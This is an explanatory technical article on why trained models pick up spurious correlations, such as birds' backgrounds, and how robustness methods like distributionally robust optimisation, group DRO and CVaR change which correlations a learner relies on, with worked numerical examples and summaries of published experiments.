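# Using robustness constraints to control which correlations a learner relies on

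## What a spurious correlation is and why ordinary training uses it

A machine-learning model learns to predict from examples. Each example pairs an input, such as a photograph, with the answer the model should give, called the label. A training algorithm adjusts the model until its answers mostly agree with the labels. It does not distinguish patterns that belong to the task from patterns that happen to accompany the label in that particular collection. If most pictures of cows show grass, a model can score well by detecting grass. Researchers call the link between grass and cows a spurious correlation. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) describes a thought experiment in which a network learns to tell cows from camels by green and beige landscapes, then fails on a cow standing on a beach.

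Robustness constraints are changes to the training problem meant to keep spurious correlations out of the finished model. Ordinary training minimises average error. Constrained training also requires low error on the group of examples where the model does worst, low error on the hardest of several altered versions of the data, or a single rule that holds under all the conditions in which people gathered the data. Whether this removes a given correlation depends on what sort it is and why ordinary training picked it up.

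### A thousand bird photographs

Suppose a training set holds 1,000 photographs of birds, and the task is to sort waterbirds from landbirds.

| | Water in the background | Land in the background |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | 475 | 25 |
| Landbird | 25 | 475 |

The designer wants the model to go by the shape of the bird, which makes shape the core feature. The background is the spurious feature. Each combination of a label and a background forms a group, and the two groups of 25, where the background points to the wrong answer, are the conflicting groups. (The example is a simplified cousin of Waterbirds, a benchmark that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, put together from bird photographs and separate background scenes.)

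One possible rule uses only the background and predicts "waterbird" whenever the photograph shows water. It is right on 950 photographs, or 95%, but wrong on every photograph in the conflicting groups. A second rule uses only the bird's shape. Some birds are blurred or half hidden, so this rule is right only 90% of the time, but its accuracy is the same in every group.

Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Out of all the rules f that the model can express, ERM looks for the one with the smallest average loss over the n training examples,

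(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where xᵢ is a photograph, yᵢ its label and ℓ a penalty for a bad prediction. With a penalty of 1 per mistake, the average splits by group:

average error = 0.95 × (error where bird and background match) + 0.05 × (error where they conflict).

The background rule has an error rate of 0.05 and the shape rule 0.10, so ERM selects the background rule. Switching to the shape rule would correct 45 of the 50 conflicting photographs but misclassify 95 of the other 950, a net increase of 50 errors.

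Relying on the background becomes a problem when the model is used on photographs with a different mix of birds and backgrounds. This is one form of distribution shift, a difference between the data used in training and the data encountered in use. If half of all birds stand in front of the "wrong" background, the background rule's accuracy falls to 50%, while the shape rule's stays at 90%. The two rules are equally accurate when background and bird match in exactly nine photographs out of ten. The usual check on a model doesn't reveal the problem, because a test set drawn at random from the same collection has the same 95-to-5 mix as the training set, so the background rule again scores higher.

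### The best combination of the two cues still follows the background

A real model can weigh both cues, but at least with these numbers, the shape does not correct the errors the model makes where the background is misleading.

If the two cues err independently once the label is fixed, and both bird types are equally common, their log-odds add. The background is right 95% of the time, so it contributes ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 in favour of its answer. The shape is right 90% of the time, so it contributes ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.20. When the two agree, the total is 5.14, or odds of 171 to 1. When they disagree, the difference is 0.75, or odds of about 2.1 to 1 in favour of the background's answer, so the most accurate combined rule always follows the background. Counting gives the same result, because the cues disagree on 140 of the 1,000 photographs, and the background is right on 95 of those and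 the shape on 45.

So the combined rule gives exactly the same answers as the rule that never looks at the bird. The shape affects only how confident those answers are. Most classifiers train on log loss, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily, and the average log loss is 0.33 for the shape alone, 0.20 for the background alone and 0.12 for the two together. Using the shape as well as the background lowers the loss, so ERM favors learning it. But the resulting model is still wrong on all 50 photographs in the conflicting groups, although on 45 of them its confidence in the wrong answer falls from 95% to 68%.

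More photographs gathered the same way would not help, because they would only give a more precise estimate of the same log-odds. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls this a structural failure, meaning that a model with the desired behaviour cannot reach the best possible accuracy on the training distribution. In its medical example, a network for diagnosing skin lesions relied heavily on the surgical ink that doctors draw around lesions they judge cancerous. The doctor may have known things that the photograph does not show, so the most accurate predictor for those photographs has to use the ink. But nobody expects to find ink on a patient whom no doctor has examined yet.

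The best combined rule follows the more reliable cue. If the shape were 97% reliable (log-odds 3.48), the rule would follow the shape instead.

### Three definitions of "spurious"

So far, "spurious" has described any correlation that the bird classifier's designer didn't want it to use. The literature uses the word in at least three senses, which don't always apply to the same correlations.

In one sense, used by Arjovsky and colleagues, a correlation is spurious when it is unstable, meaning that we do not expect it to hold in the future as it did in the past. For example, the 95% match between birds and backgrounds may reflect where photographers in one country like to stand, and the figure might be 80% in another country.

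Statisticians define spurious correlations causally. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of the subject, describes a spurious correlation as one that is coincidental or confounded by an external variable. One can test for this by changing the feature, leaving the rest of the input alone and checking whether the correct label changes. A duck is still a duck if the lake behind it is replaced with a meadow. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) turns this test into a condition on the model. If X(z) is the input as it would have been had the feature Z taken the value z, then the model f is counterfactually invariant to Z when f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for every pair of values z and z′. The paper also describes two ways in which a non-causal link gets into a dataset. In confounding, a third factor drives both the feature and the label. In selection,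 the rule for what enters the dataset creates the link. For example, if a collection of film reviews admits only films with at least 100 reviews, and only excellent horror films attract that many, then genre will predict the score.

For images, the causal test works only if "the correct label" means the label a competent person would give to the altered photograph. A bird's species determines its shape, not the other way around, so retouching a duck's bill in a photograph does not change the duck's species. If "the correct label" meant the bird's actual species, the test would count shape as spurious too.

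The third sense is intention: the designer does not want the feature used. Veitch and colleagues start from this one, and describe a spurious correlation informally as a model's dependence on something that an analyst thinks should not matter. It also seems to be the commonest in practice. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, read 287 papers to see what their authors held against the correlations they called spurious. In 126 papers (44%) the complaint was that the correlation does not generalise to new data, which is the stability sense. In 104 it was irrelevant to the task, in 80 it was harmful, and in 53 a human would not have used it, all of which are judgements about what a model ought to do. Only 12 papers, 4%, relied on a causal definition. (A paper could count under several headings.)

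### Cases where the definitions disagree

For the cow on the beach all three senses give the same verdict. Other standard examples are less tidy.

A 2018 study by Zech and colleagues, which Bell and Wang discuss, examined a network that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from three American hospitals. The network had learned to find a small metal token that technicians place on the patient and that shows in the corner of the image. The token's position revealed the hospital, and hospitals differ in how many of their patients have pneumonia. Moving the token doesn't affect whether a patient has pneumonia, so the correlation is spurious in the causal sense. Its stability depends on where the network is used. Inside those hospitals the cue would keep working as long as technicians kept their habits and the patient mix stayed the same, but at a new hospital it is worthless. Whether the cue is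 spurious from the designer's point of view is less obvious, since a doctor may reasonably consider how common a disease is locally. The designer objects to a diagnosis that relies on the local rate and hardly on the lungs.

In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, blond men are rare, so a network trained to recognise blond hair can use gender as a cue. Whether this correlation counts as spurious depends almost entirely on what the classifier is intended to use. The correlation may well be stable, since new celebrity photographs would probably show the same pattern. The causal test is inconclusive, because editing a face to look male doesn't change the hair, but customs about who dyes their hair plausibly do make hair colour depend on gender. The firm objection is that a hair-colour classifier should not use gender, and that it will misclassify blond men if it does.

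In natural language inference, a model has to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" and "nobody" are correlated with contradiction in the MultiNLI dataset, which Sagawa and colleagues attribute to artefacts of how crowdworkers wrote the sentences. The correlation is therefore unlikely to hold in text from other sources. But adding "never" to a sentence very often changes the correct label, so the word is not spurious by the causal test. Designers want a model to take negation into account, but not to treat it as a sign of contradiction regardless of what the other sentence says. A constraint that made the model ignore negation entirely would remove this shortcut, but it would also remove much of the task.

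In the running example, the link between bird and background reflects where ducks live as well as where photographers take pictures, so a birdwatcher who sees a distant shape on a lake is right to lean towards "waterbird". The background is spurious by the causal test but, for ordinary use in the wild, mostly not by the stability test. Bell and Wang point out that Waterbirds assumes the background to be irrelevant. They give the parallel case of the height of the tide and the brightness of the night. Both depend on the moon, so one reliably predicts the other although neither causes the other. Whether to use the habitat depends on the job. An identification app for walkers should probably use it, but a survey looking for birds outside their usual range should not, because the photographs of interest are the ones in the conflicting groups.

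A workable definition of a spurious feature has to account for both stability and the designer's intention. A feature is spurious if it predicts the label in training, but the designer either does not expect it to do so in use or does not want the model to rely on it. Whether a correlation is spurious therefore depends on the use, and the same correlation in a set of photographs can be spurious for one project and helpful for another.

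### What the data alone can establish

The background matches the bird in 95% of the 1,000 photographs. If the background of each photograph is labeled, we can also measure how well a given model does on each group. We can't determine from the photographs whether the 95% will persist, how the model would respond to pictures that nobody took, or what the designer wants.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, show the difficulty with a toy problem. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. At least three rules solve this task: go by shape, count white pixels (the moons are smaller), or go by location. All three also solve a test set made in the same way, so a score on that test set can't show which rule the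 network learned. Nothing in the training images marked shape as the intended rule, and the network had learned location. It dropped to random guessing once the objects moved.

Recording where data came from can help identify spurious correlations. An environment is a part of the data gathered under one set of conditions, such as one country or one hospital. If cows stand on grass in 80% of the pictures from one country and 90% of those from another, that variation is evidence that grass is an unreliable sign of a cow. Arjovsky and colleagues observe that researchers normally lose this evidence by shuffling all their examples together before splitting them into training and test sets. Keeping environments separate helps only when the correlation varies between them. If every hospital in the study places its token by the same convention and has the same link between token and disease, the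 correlation will look stable.

The causal sense is even harder to check because counterfactual invariance concerns pairs of inputs that differ only in the spurious feature, and ordinary datasets do not contain such pairs. Veitch and colleagues derive statistical patterns that an invariant model must show in observed data, but a model can show them without being invariant. A designer also has to specify which changes matter, and cannot avoid this by requiring the model to work under every possible shift. Bell and Wang note that every correlation, even the one between a bird's shape and its species, fails in some distribution, so that requirement would make every correlation spurious. Group labels, separate environments and a list of plausible shifts are different ways to specify in the training problem which changes matter.

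### Why networks use the background even when the shape would do

In the example so far, ERM used the background because it was the better cue. Suppose now that every photograph is sharp and the shape predicts the label 100% of the time. The shape rule then has the lowest average error, and adding the background cannot improve it. Even though accuracy no longer conflicts with what the designer wants, ERM often still produces a model that uses the background.

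Part of the explanation is that ERM specifies which rules are good but not how an algorithm finds one. Geirhos and colleagues use the term shortcut for a rule that does well on test data resembling the training data but fails on data that differ systematically from them. In their account, the shortcut a network learns depends on its architecture, the training data, the loss function and the optimisation procedure. The architecture matters in the star-and-moon problem, for instance, because a convolutional network processes every part of an image in the same way and so could not have taken the location shortcut. The usual log loss matters because it does little to drive further learning once a simple predictor fits the examples. If the background accounts for 950 photographs early in training, only 50 are left to supply most of the remaining pressure to learn shape. *Examining and Combating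 Spurious Features under Distribution Shift* contains a proof that models can pick up spurious features even when the labels are correct and consistent and only the mix of inputs is skewed.

The optimisation procedure introduces simplicity bias, the tendency of standard training to arrive at simple rules. Researchers long saw this as an advantage, since simple rules tend to generalise. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) set out to measure its drawbacks. They measured a feature's simplicity by the fewest straight pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best accuracy from that feature. Their best-known experiment used networks that are now dated, such as ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, but its design is clean. The 50,000 training images showed a handwritten 0 above a photograph of a car in one class and a handwritten 1 above a photograph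 of a truck in the other. Either half of the image was enough to solve the task or nearly solve it, and a network that saw only the vehicles reached 95.4% accuracy.

The networks reached 100% accuracy on the combined images using only the digits. When the experimenters randomly replaced the vehicle halves, which removed their correlation with the label, the networks' outputs stayed essentially the same. Randomly replacing the digits scrambled the outputs completely.

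A second test in the same paper is more like the bird example. Small networks were trained on artificial data with one simple cue that was right 95% of the time and many complex cues that were each right 100% of the time. They settled at about 95% accuracy, and fell to chance when the simple cue no longer predicted the label. The same networks learned the complex cues perfectly when the simple one was absent. So simplicity bias can lead a network to rely on a spurious feature even when doing so makes it less accurate on the training distribution, which we would not expect from any argument based on log-odds.

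It is less certain how far this applies to real photographs. Shah and colleagues built their datasets so that one feature was much simpler than the rest. They hypothesize that the spurious features in natural data are the simple ones, which is plausible for backgrounds and textures. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, pointed out that earlier demonstrations had to use semi-synthetic images because there was no general definition of a feature. They supplied a rigorous definition and established the bias for networks with one hidden layer, but the networks in use are much deeper. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that some groups can also fare worse simply because their examples are more complex for the model, even with balanced data and no obvious shortcut.

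Spurious correlations still affect large language models. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) generated biographies of 20,000 fictional people and controlled how often a surname determined a fact such as a birthplace. As the link grew stronger, language models recalled facts about people in their training data less accurately and answered "I don't know" less often about people who were not in it. Increasing model size from 100 million to 1 billion parameters did not help. Today's leading systems are far larger, and the paper's evidence on them, including GPT-5, is indirect. On factual questions, these models were more confident and more consistent when the names in the question and in their answer often occurred together in Wikipedia articles, even when the answer was wrong. Co-occurrence is only a rough stand-in for a spurious correlation, since names linked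 by a true fact usually occur together too.

D'Amour and colleagues found that training runs can differ a good deal, even though simplicity bias would suggest that they all end up with the same shortcut. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on data like the training data but behave differently elsewhere. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on the ImageNet photographs, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the arbitrary starting point and order of training. On ordinary test images, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary images did not usefully predict how well it would do on the pixelated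 ones.

The same held for gender stereotypes about professions, a recognisably spurious cue. Copies of the language model BERT that differed only in their seeds all scored between 0.87 and 0.90 on the same task. But the correlation between their tendency to associate professions with men or women and American employment figures ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, so some copies relied on the stereotype far more than others without doing better at the task.

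These results are consistent with simplicity bias if the bias determines which cue a model learns when one cue is much simpler than the others, as digits are compared with trucks, and chance matters more when the cues are closer in simplicity. No experiment described here tests that interpretation directly. In either case, the training data allowed a better model, but the training procedure did not reliably find it.

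That changes what a robustness constraint has to do. For the blurred birds, with a shape cue that is right 90% of the time, moving the model from background to shape raises accuracy in the conflicting groups from 0 to 90% but lowers average accuracy from 95% to 90%, and someone has to decide that the gain justifies the loss. With sharp birds, the constraint only has to select a model that uses shape from among models with equally good average accuracy, and D'Amour and colleagues suggest that this need not reduce accuracy on the training distribution. A designer who sees only a finished model's average accuracy cannot tell which case applies.

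## How the choice of possible distributions decides which correlations survive

ERM judges a rule on a single distribution, the one that produced the training data. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) judges it on a whole set of distributions, called the uncertainty set, and counts only the worst result. Writing Q for the set and θ for the adjustable numbers in the model, DRO looks for the θ that solves

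min over θ of max over q in Q of E_q[ℓ(f_θ(x), y)],

where E_q means the average over data from the distribution q. The principle comes from the statistician Abraham Wald, who in the 1940s proposed choosing the decision whose worst possible outcome is least bad. It helps to picture an adversary who looks at the model and then picks the member of Q on which it does worst. If Q contains nothing but the training distribution, the adversary has no choice to make and DRO is the same as ERM.

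A designer who uses DRO therefore has to decide which distributions the adversary may pick. Allowing more distributions does not necessarily make a model rely less on the background. With the bird photographs, training against one fairly large set produces the background rule again.

### Four kinds of uncertainty set

A divergence ball contains every distribution within a set distance of the training distribution p, where distance measures how unevenly p must be reweighted to produce the other distribution. In *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) write r = q/p for the weight an adversary gives an example when it chooses a distribution q from the ball. The weights must average 1 under p, and the average of f(r) under p may not exceed a budget δ, where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Choosing f(r) = r log r gives the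 Kullback–Leibler divergence, and f(r) = (r − 1)² gives the chi-squared divergence. The adversary can raise or lower the weight of any training example but cannot add new ones.

A related set contains every subpopulation, named or not, that makes up at least a fraction α of the data. No example's weight may exceed 1/α. The adversary maximises the loss by choosing the fraction α of examples with the highest loss, so DRO minimises the average loss over those examples. This average is called conditional value at risk (CVaR), a term from finance.

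In a Wasserstein ball, distance measures how far the examples have to move, so the adversary can alter the inputs themselves. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, identify this as the main difference from divergence balls, which can only reweight existing examples. Letting the adversary change each photograph's pixel values slightly gives adversarial training, the standard defence against alterations too faint for people to notice, though it usually reduces accuracy somewhat. The effect on a correlation depends on how distance is measured. A faint change of pixels can erase a fine texture, but a lake still looks like a lake, so the background rule survives. A measure that treated a change of background as a small move would break the rule, but choosing that measure would require knowing that the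 background was the problem.

The last kind of set consists of all mixtures of known groups. If P_g is the distribution of group g, the set contains every Σ β_g P_g in which the shares β_g are non-negative and add up to 1. The adversary chooses the shares but cannot change the distribution within a group. The worst mixture always puts all the weight on the worst group, so DRO over this set (group DRO) minimises that group's loss. Some of these mixtures are very far from the training data by any ordinary measure, but they differ from it only in the few directions the designer has picked, whereas a ball extends a limited distance in every direction.

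### The bird example under two of the sets

Suppose the adversary can choose any 200 of the 1,000 photographs, or 20% of the data. Against the background rule, it chooses all 50 photographs that the rule gets wrong and 150 that the rule gets right, so the worst-case error rate is 50/200 = 25%. The shape rule gets 100 photographs wrong, so its worst-case error rate is 100/200 = 50%. DRO therefore selects the background rule, as ERM did.

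Now suppose the adversary can change only the proportions of the four groups. If the two conflicting groups make up a share w of the weight, the background rule has an error rate of w, while the shape rule's error rate stays at 10%. The shape rule has the lower worst-case error once the set of possible distributions includes mixtures with w above 10%.

| What the adversary may choose | Worst error, background rule | Worst error, shape rule |
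|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ERM) | 5% | 10% |
| Any 20% of the photographs | 25% | 50% |
| Any 5% of the photographs | 100% | 100% |
| Group mixtures with at most 10% conflicting | 10% | 10% |
| Any group mixture | 100% | 10% |

Both adversaries can put more weight on ducks in meadows. An adversary that can reweight individual photographs can also target the shape rule by putting more weight on the blurred birds from all four groups, which outnumber the ducks in meadows. An adversary that can only reweight whole groups must give a group's clear photographs more weight along with its blurred ones.

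### Why a free choice of examples leads back to ordinary training

Hu and colleagues proved that the result for the 20% set holds for any divergence ball when the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. Each rule has an average error, R, and a worst error over the ball, R_adv. If a rule's R_adv is below 1, it has a lower R_adv than another rule exactly when it has a lower R. If its R_adv is 1, then R_adv is also 1 for every rule with the same or a higher R.

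This happens because the loss takes only two values, one for right and one for wrong. The adversary raises the error by moving weight from examples the rule gets right to examples it gets wrong, so how far the error can rise depends on how many examples are wrong, regardless of which ones. *Boosted CVaR Classification* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) gives an especially simple form of this result, in which the error on the worst fraction α of the data is min{1, R/α}, where R is the rule's average error. Shrinking α does not help. A designer needs α = 2.5% to be sure of covering a single conflicting group of 25 photographs, and at that α both rules have a worst error of 100%, so the objective does not favor either one.

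The CVaR result applies only to classifiers that always give the same answer to the same input. It does not apply to a classifier that flips a coin for each photograph to decide whether to follow the background or the shape. The two rules are both wrong on only 5 photographs, so this classifier's expected error over the worst 5% of the data is 55%, compared with 100% for either rule alone, but it still follows the background half the time.

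Hu and colleagues prove two further theorems that cover smooth losses such as log loss, which most classifiers train on. If the model can express any rule and the true distribution is known, then for the usual classification losses, DRO over a divergence ball has a solution that gives the same answers as the most accurate classifier for the training distribution. DRO can change how confident those answers are without changing the answers themselves. In the bird example, this solution follows the background whenever the cues disagree.

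For the limited models and finite data used in practice, the theorem covers classifiers with a single numerical output. It shows that any solution DRO training can converge to is one that ERM with a steeper loss can also converge to. A steeper loss penalises large errors even more heavily relative to small ones. This can move the decision boundary, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it to move in the direction the designer wants, and a steeper loss makes the model more sensitive to outliers. In regression, where people usually train and test on the same loss, worst-case training can provide the intended robustness, though it also makes the model more sensitive to outliers.

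The proofs rely on the adversary's freedom to weight each example separately. Hu and colleagues' remedy is to give all the examples in a group the same weight, with the user supplying the groups. For the chi-squared divergence and a moderate budget δ, the worst error then becomes

R + √δ × (standard deviation of the error across groups, weighted by group size).

The background rule's worst-case error is 5% + √δ × 21.8%. The shape rule's is 10% for any δ, because its error is the same in every group. The two are equal at δ ≈ 0.053, which is just large enough to double the weight of the conflicting groups from 5% to 10%. If individual examples can be reweighted instead of whole groups, the worst-case errors at the same δ are 10% for the background rule and 16.9% for the shape rule.

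Hu and colleagues tested this with linear classifiers on eight fairly small datasets, using the classes as groups. They scored each classifier by its error after the worst reweighting of the classes. On a letter-recognition dataset, this error was 36.6% for ERM, 34.7% for DRO without groups and 22.5% for DRO with groups. Ordinary error rose from 14.3% under ERM to 19.3% under DRO with groups. DRO with groups beat ERM on seven of the eight datasets, while DRO without groups had a higher ordinary error than ERM on all eight. The test favours DRO with groups because it applies exactly the shift that method trains against, but the results do support the prediction that DRO without groups helps little.

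Letting an adversary choose examples freely can still help when ERM has missed a better rule. For the sharp birds, shape always predicts the label, so the shape rule makes no errors. The background rule's average error, which is what ERM minimizes, is only 5 percentage points higher, and simplicity bias may keep a network from finding the shape rule. Concentrating the loss on the worst 20% of the data raises the background rule's error to 25%, which makes the gap five times as large.

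### Protecting groups that nobody has labelled

Defining the possible distributions as mixtures of groups requires group labels, which are often unavailable. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, 2018) wanted to protect minority users of services such as speech recognition, which rarely record users' groups. They showed that a large enough chi-squared ball covers every group above a given size. If the smallest group is a fraction α of the data, no group's average loss can exceed the worst average loss over a ball of radius (1/α − 1)².

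In training, the method ignores examples with a loss below a threshold η and penalises the rest by the square of the excess. A designer can treat η as a setting to tune.

Their simulation had two groups of users, and users left the service in proportion to its error rate for their group. One classifier could do well on both groups, but the best linear classifier for either group alone was right only half the time on the other. ERM started out fair. Then chance fluctuations made one group slightly smaller, so ERM fitted that group a little worse and more of its members left. In most runs, accuracy fell quickly after about 300 rounds. DRO's accuracy stayed at about 80%.

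They also ran a test with people, on an autocomplete system for tweets in African-American English and Standard American English. They trained simple language models, which predict each word from the one before, on 366,361 tweets with different proportions of the two dialects. Paid workers then retyped tweets using one of the models, rated their satisfaction, and said whether they would use the system again, giving 1,000 responses. When these answers were projected forward over time, DRO raised median satisfaction for the minority dialect from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and retention from 0.7 to 0.85, with a slight loss for the majority. The study only simulated users leaving and returning, and the workers were copying a dialect that may not have been their own.

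These successes are consistent with the theorem of Hu and colleagues. In the simulation, the model was limited to straight boundaries, and in the autocomplete study the output that matters is a set of probabilities rather than a right-or-wrong answer. For classification by a flexible model, the guarantee is true but can be uninformative. Covering a group of 25 photographs out of 1,000 requires a radius of 39² = 1,521, but putting all the weight on a single photograph requires only 999, so any rule that makes even one mistake has a worst-case error of 100%. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that their bound can be loose for this kind of loss. They advise against using the method for decisions about loans, criminality or admissions, where the minority that DRO picks out may not be the one that has suffered discrimination.

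### Hard examples and wrong examples

An adversary that relies on loss alone also cannot distinguish a member of a neglected group from a labelling mistake. Suppose a model follows the background and an annotator mislabels a duck on a lake as a landbird. The duck then has the same loss as a real landbird in front of a lake. If annotators get 1% of the labels wrong, about five of the 475 waterbirds over water will be labelled as landbirds. Added to the 25 real landbirds over water, they make up a sixth of that group.

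Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) found in *DORO* that this problem can wipe out the benefit of DRO. They used COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, with 5,049 training examples. On the original data, DRO with either CVaR or a chi-squared ball did worse than ERM, both on average and for the worst demographic group, and its accuracy fluctuated during training. They then trained a model with ERM and removed the 200 examples with the highest loss, doing this five times in total. On the remaining 4,049 examples, both versions of DRO became accurate and stable. Flipping 20% of the labels in the cleaned data hurt ERM slightly and DRO badly. The label flips are clearer evidence that outliers harm DRO, because the removal step may well have discarded some hard but correct examples too.

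Their remedy, also called DORO, discards the small fraction ε of each batch with the highest loss and applies DRO to the rest. They tested it on COMPAS, on hair colour in CelebA, and on CivilComments, a dataset of online comments that a model must classify as toxic or non-toxic. Each cell below gives average accuracy, then worst-group accuracy, in percent.

| | ERM | CVaR | CVaR with DORO |
|---|---|---|---|
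| COMPAS | 69.3 / 68.8 | 68.5 / 68.2 | 69.4 / 69.1 |
| CelebA | 95.0 / 53.9 | 82.8 / 66.4 | 92.9 / 72.2 |
| CivilComments | 92.0 / 64.6 | 89.1 / 63.9 | 90.5 / 68.0 |

On CelebA, even plain CVaR raises worst-group accuracy by 12 points. Blond hair is usually visible in a photograph, so CelebA is probably closer to the sharp birds than to the blurred ones, and extra weight on the hard examples leads the network to use a cue that was already available. The comparison favors the methods that train without group labels, because Zhai and colleagues used group labels to choose the best model from each run. They report that every method they tried for choosing a model without labels was unsatisfactory.

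The usable range of ε is also narrow. The smallest group in CelebA is about 0.8% of the data, and the best value of ε was 0.5%. Worst-group accuracy eventually fell as ε increased, as one would expect if the filter had begun to discard the people it was meant to protect. The method also has weak theoretical support. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) points out that the algorithm is not guaranteed to converge, and that its filter can fail even at estimating a mean from contaminated data.

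Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong, in *Distributionally Robust Losses Against Mixture Covariate Shifts*, instead let the adversary choose a subpopulation by its inputs but not its labels, and score each input by its expected loss over the labels it might have had. They fit a line, for example, to data in which 85% of the points are on the right and noisy, and 15% are on the left and not noisy. The usual CVaR adversary picks mostly noisy points on the right, whereas an adversary limited to inputs picks the neglected points on the left, and the resulting line fits both sides. The expected loss is hard to estimate when each input appears only once, so the method has to assume that this loss varies smoothly across inputs.

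This deals with noise, but it would not make the blurred-bird classifier drop the background. Among photographs in which the two cues disagree, the background is right 68% of the time. An adversary who can change only how many such photographs there are cannot change that percentage, so following the background remains the best way to label each of them. To break the correlation, the set has to include distributions in which the same photograph more often has a different label. Reweighting the groups produces such distributions, because the groups are defined partly by the label. Duchi and colleagues recognise that assuming a fixed relation between input and label can be too optimistic when something unmeasured affects the label, and they extend their method to allow for limited changes in that relation.

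### Shifts inside a group

Group mixtures treat the examples in each group as a faithful sample of it, which is a strong assumption for a group of 25 photographs. Jo and colleagues add a second level to the set of possible distributions. The adversary first chooses any mixture of the groups, as in group DRO, and then shifts each group's distribution within a Wasserstein ball of radius ε/√n_g, where n_g is the number of training examples in the group. In the bird example, the groups of 25 would get a radius more than four times that of the groups of 475.

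They measure distance in the network's last internal layer, because they consider nearby points there similar in meaning, and they don't allow a shift to change the label. Each training step moves the example's internal representation a little in the direction that raises the loss, increases the weight of its group if the loss is high, and then updates the network. This minimises an upper bound on the worst loss, since some shifted representations may not correspond to any possible image.

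To test the method, Jo and colleagues changed the smallest group between training and test. In CelebA, the blond men wore no glasses in training and all wore glasses in the test. The new method raised worst-group accuracy from 59.8% with group DRO to 72.1%. In Waterbirds, the waterbirds over land were waterfowl in training and seabirds in the test, and accuracy rose from 91.7% to 93.7%. In a set of coloured handwritten digits, where colour is the spurious feature, the test images of the smallest group were rotated by 90 degrees, and accuracy rose from 65.9% to 71.8%.

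Average accuracy differed by about a point or less in each case. On the original versions of the three datasets, the new method improved worst-group accuracy by at most 1.1 points. All of these figures are averages over three runs, and the experimenters designed the shifts themselves. The CelebA result is still a reason for caution about group DRO, whose worst-group accuracy there was 89.3% before the shift, in which the blond men wore glasses. The new method recovered less than half of the accuracy that group DRO lost.

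### When a constraint makes a learner drop a correlation

Four conditions have to hold together before a constraint can be expected to move a learner from a spurious feature to the core feature.

1. The uncertainty set contains distributions in which the correlation breaks. Suppose the designer groups the bird photographs by season, and bird and background match 95% of the time in every season. Every mixture of seasons leaves the background rule at 5% error and the shape rule at 10%, so the constraint changes nothing.

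2. The break raises the training objective, and by enough to make the alternative look better. A network that has memorised the 50 conflicting photographs has almost no loss on them, and multiplying almost nothing by a large weight has little effect, even if the network would fail on new photographs of the same kind.

3. The learner can find a predictor that does better in those cases. If every bird were too blurred to recognise, the safest output under all group mixtures would be even odds for every photograph, which drops the background and leaves a useless classifier. And where the shape is visible, training still has to find it in spite of simplicity bias.

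4. The labels in those cases are right. Waterbirds labels three species of landbird as waterbirds. When Jo and colleagues corrected the labels, the worst-group accuracy of group DRO rose from 90.6% to 94.1%. A constraint that puts extra weight on such photographs trains the model to repeat the annotators' mistake.

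## Training on the worst group

Group DRO needs a designer who knows which correlation to worry about and can say which group each training example belongs to. It then trains directly for the groups where the correlation misleads. If L_g(θ) is the average loss on group g of a model with parameters θ, group DRO solves

min over θ of max over g of L_g(θ).

The formula can omit mixtures because the loss on a mixture with shares β_g is Σ β_g L_g(θ), a weighted average of the group losses, which cannot exceed the largest of them. A mixture's loss can equal the worst group's loss, as it does for any split between the two conflicting groups under the background rule.

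### The algorithm, one step at a time

Computing every group's loss over the whole dataset before each change to the model would be far too slow. An earlier algorithm picked the group with the worst average loss at each step, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. Their own version keeps a weight q_g for each of the m groups, starting at 1/m, and repeats four operations:

1. Pick a group g at random, with equal probability for each group, and draw a training example (x, y) from it.
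2. Multiply q_g by exp(η_q × ℓ(f_θ(x), y)), where the step size η_q sets how fast the weights react to the loss.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Change the model's parameters by a gradient step scaled by the group's weight: θ ← θ − η_θ q_g ∇ℓ(f_θ(x), y).

Suppose the bird classifier currently follows the background. Each group starts with 25% of the weight, η_q is 1, and a mistake counts as a loss of 1. After one draw from each of the four groups, the weights of the two conflicting groups have grown by a factor of e, about 2.72, and the other two have not changed, because exp(0) = 1. The conflicting groups' share of the weight is now

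(0.50 × 2.72) / (0.50 × 2.72 + 0.50) = 73%,

up from 50%. A single draw from just one conflicting group would have taken it to 65%. If the model did not change, a second round would raise the share to 88% and a third to 95%. With a step size of 0.1, the first round would only move it from 50% to 52.5%.

The model also changes, because every draw produces a gradient step, and the steps from the conflicting groups get larger as their weights grow. If the model learns the shape rule, its error rate is 10% in every group. All four weights then grow at the same average rate, and the division in the third operation cancels the growth. If training overshoots and the model starts to predict the opposite of what the background suggests, the large groups have higher losses and their weights rise instead.

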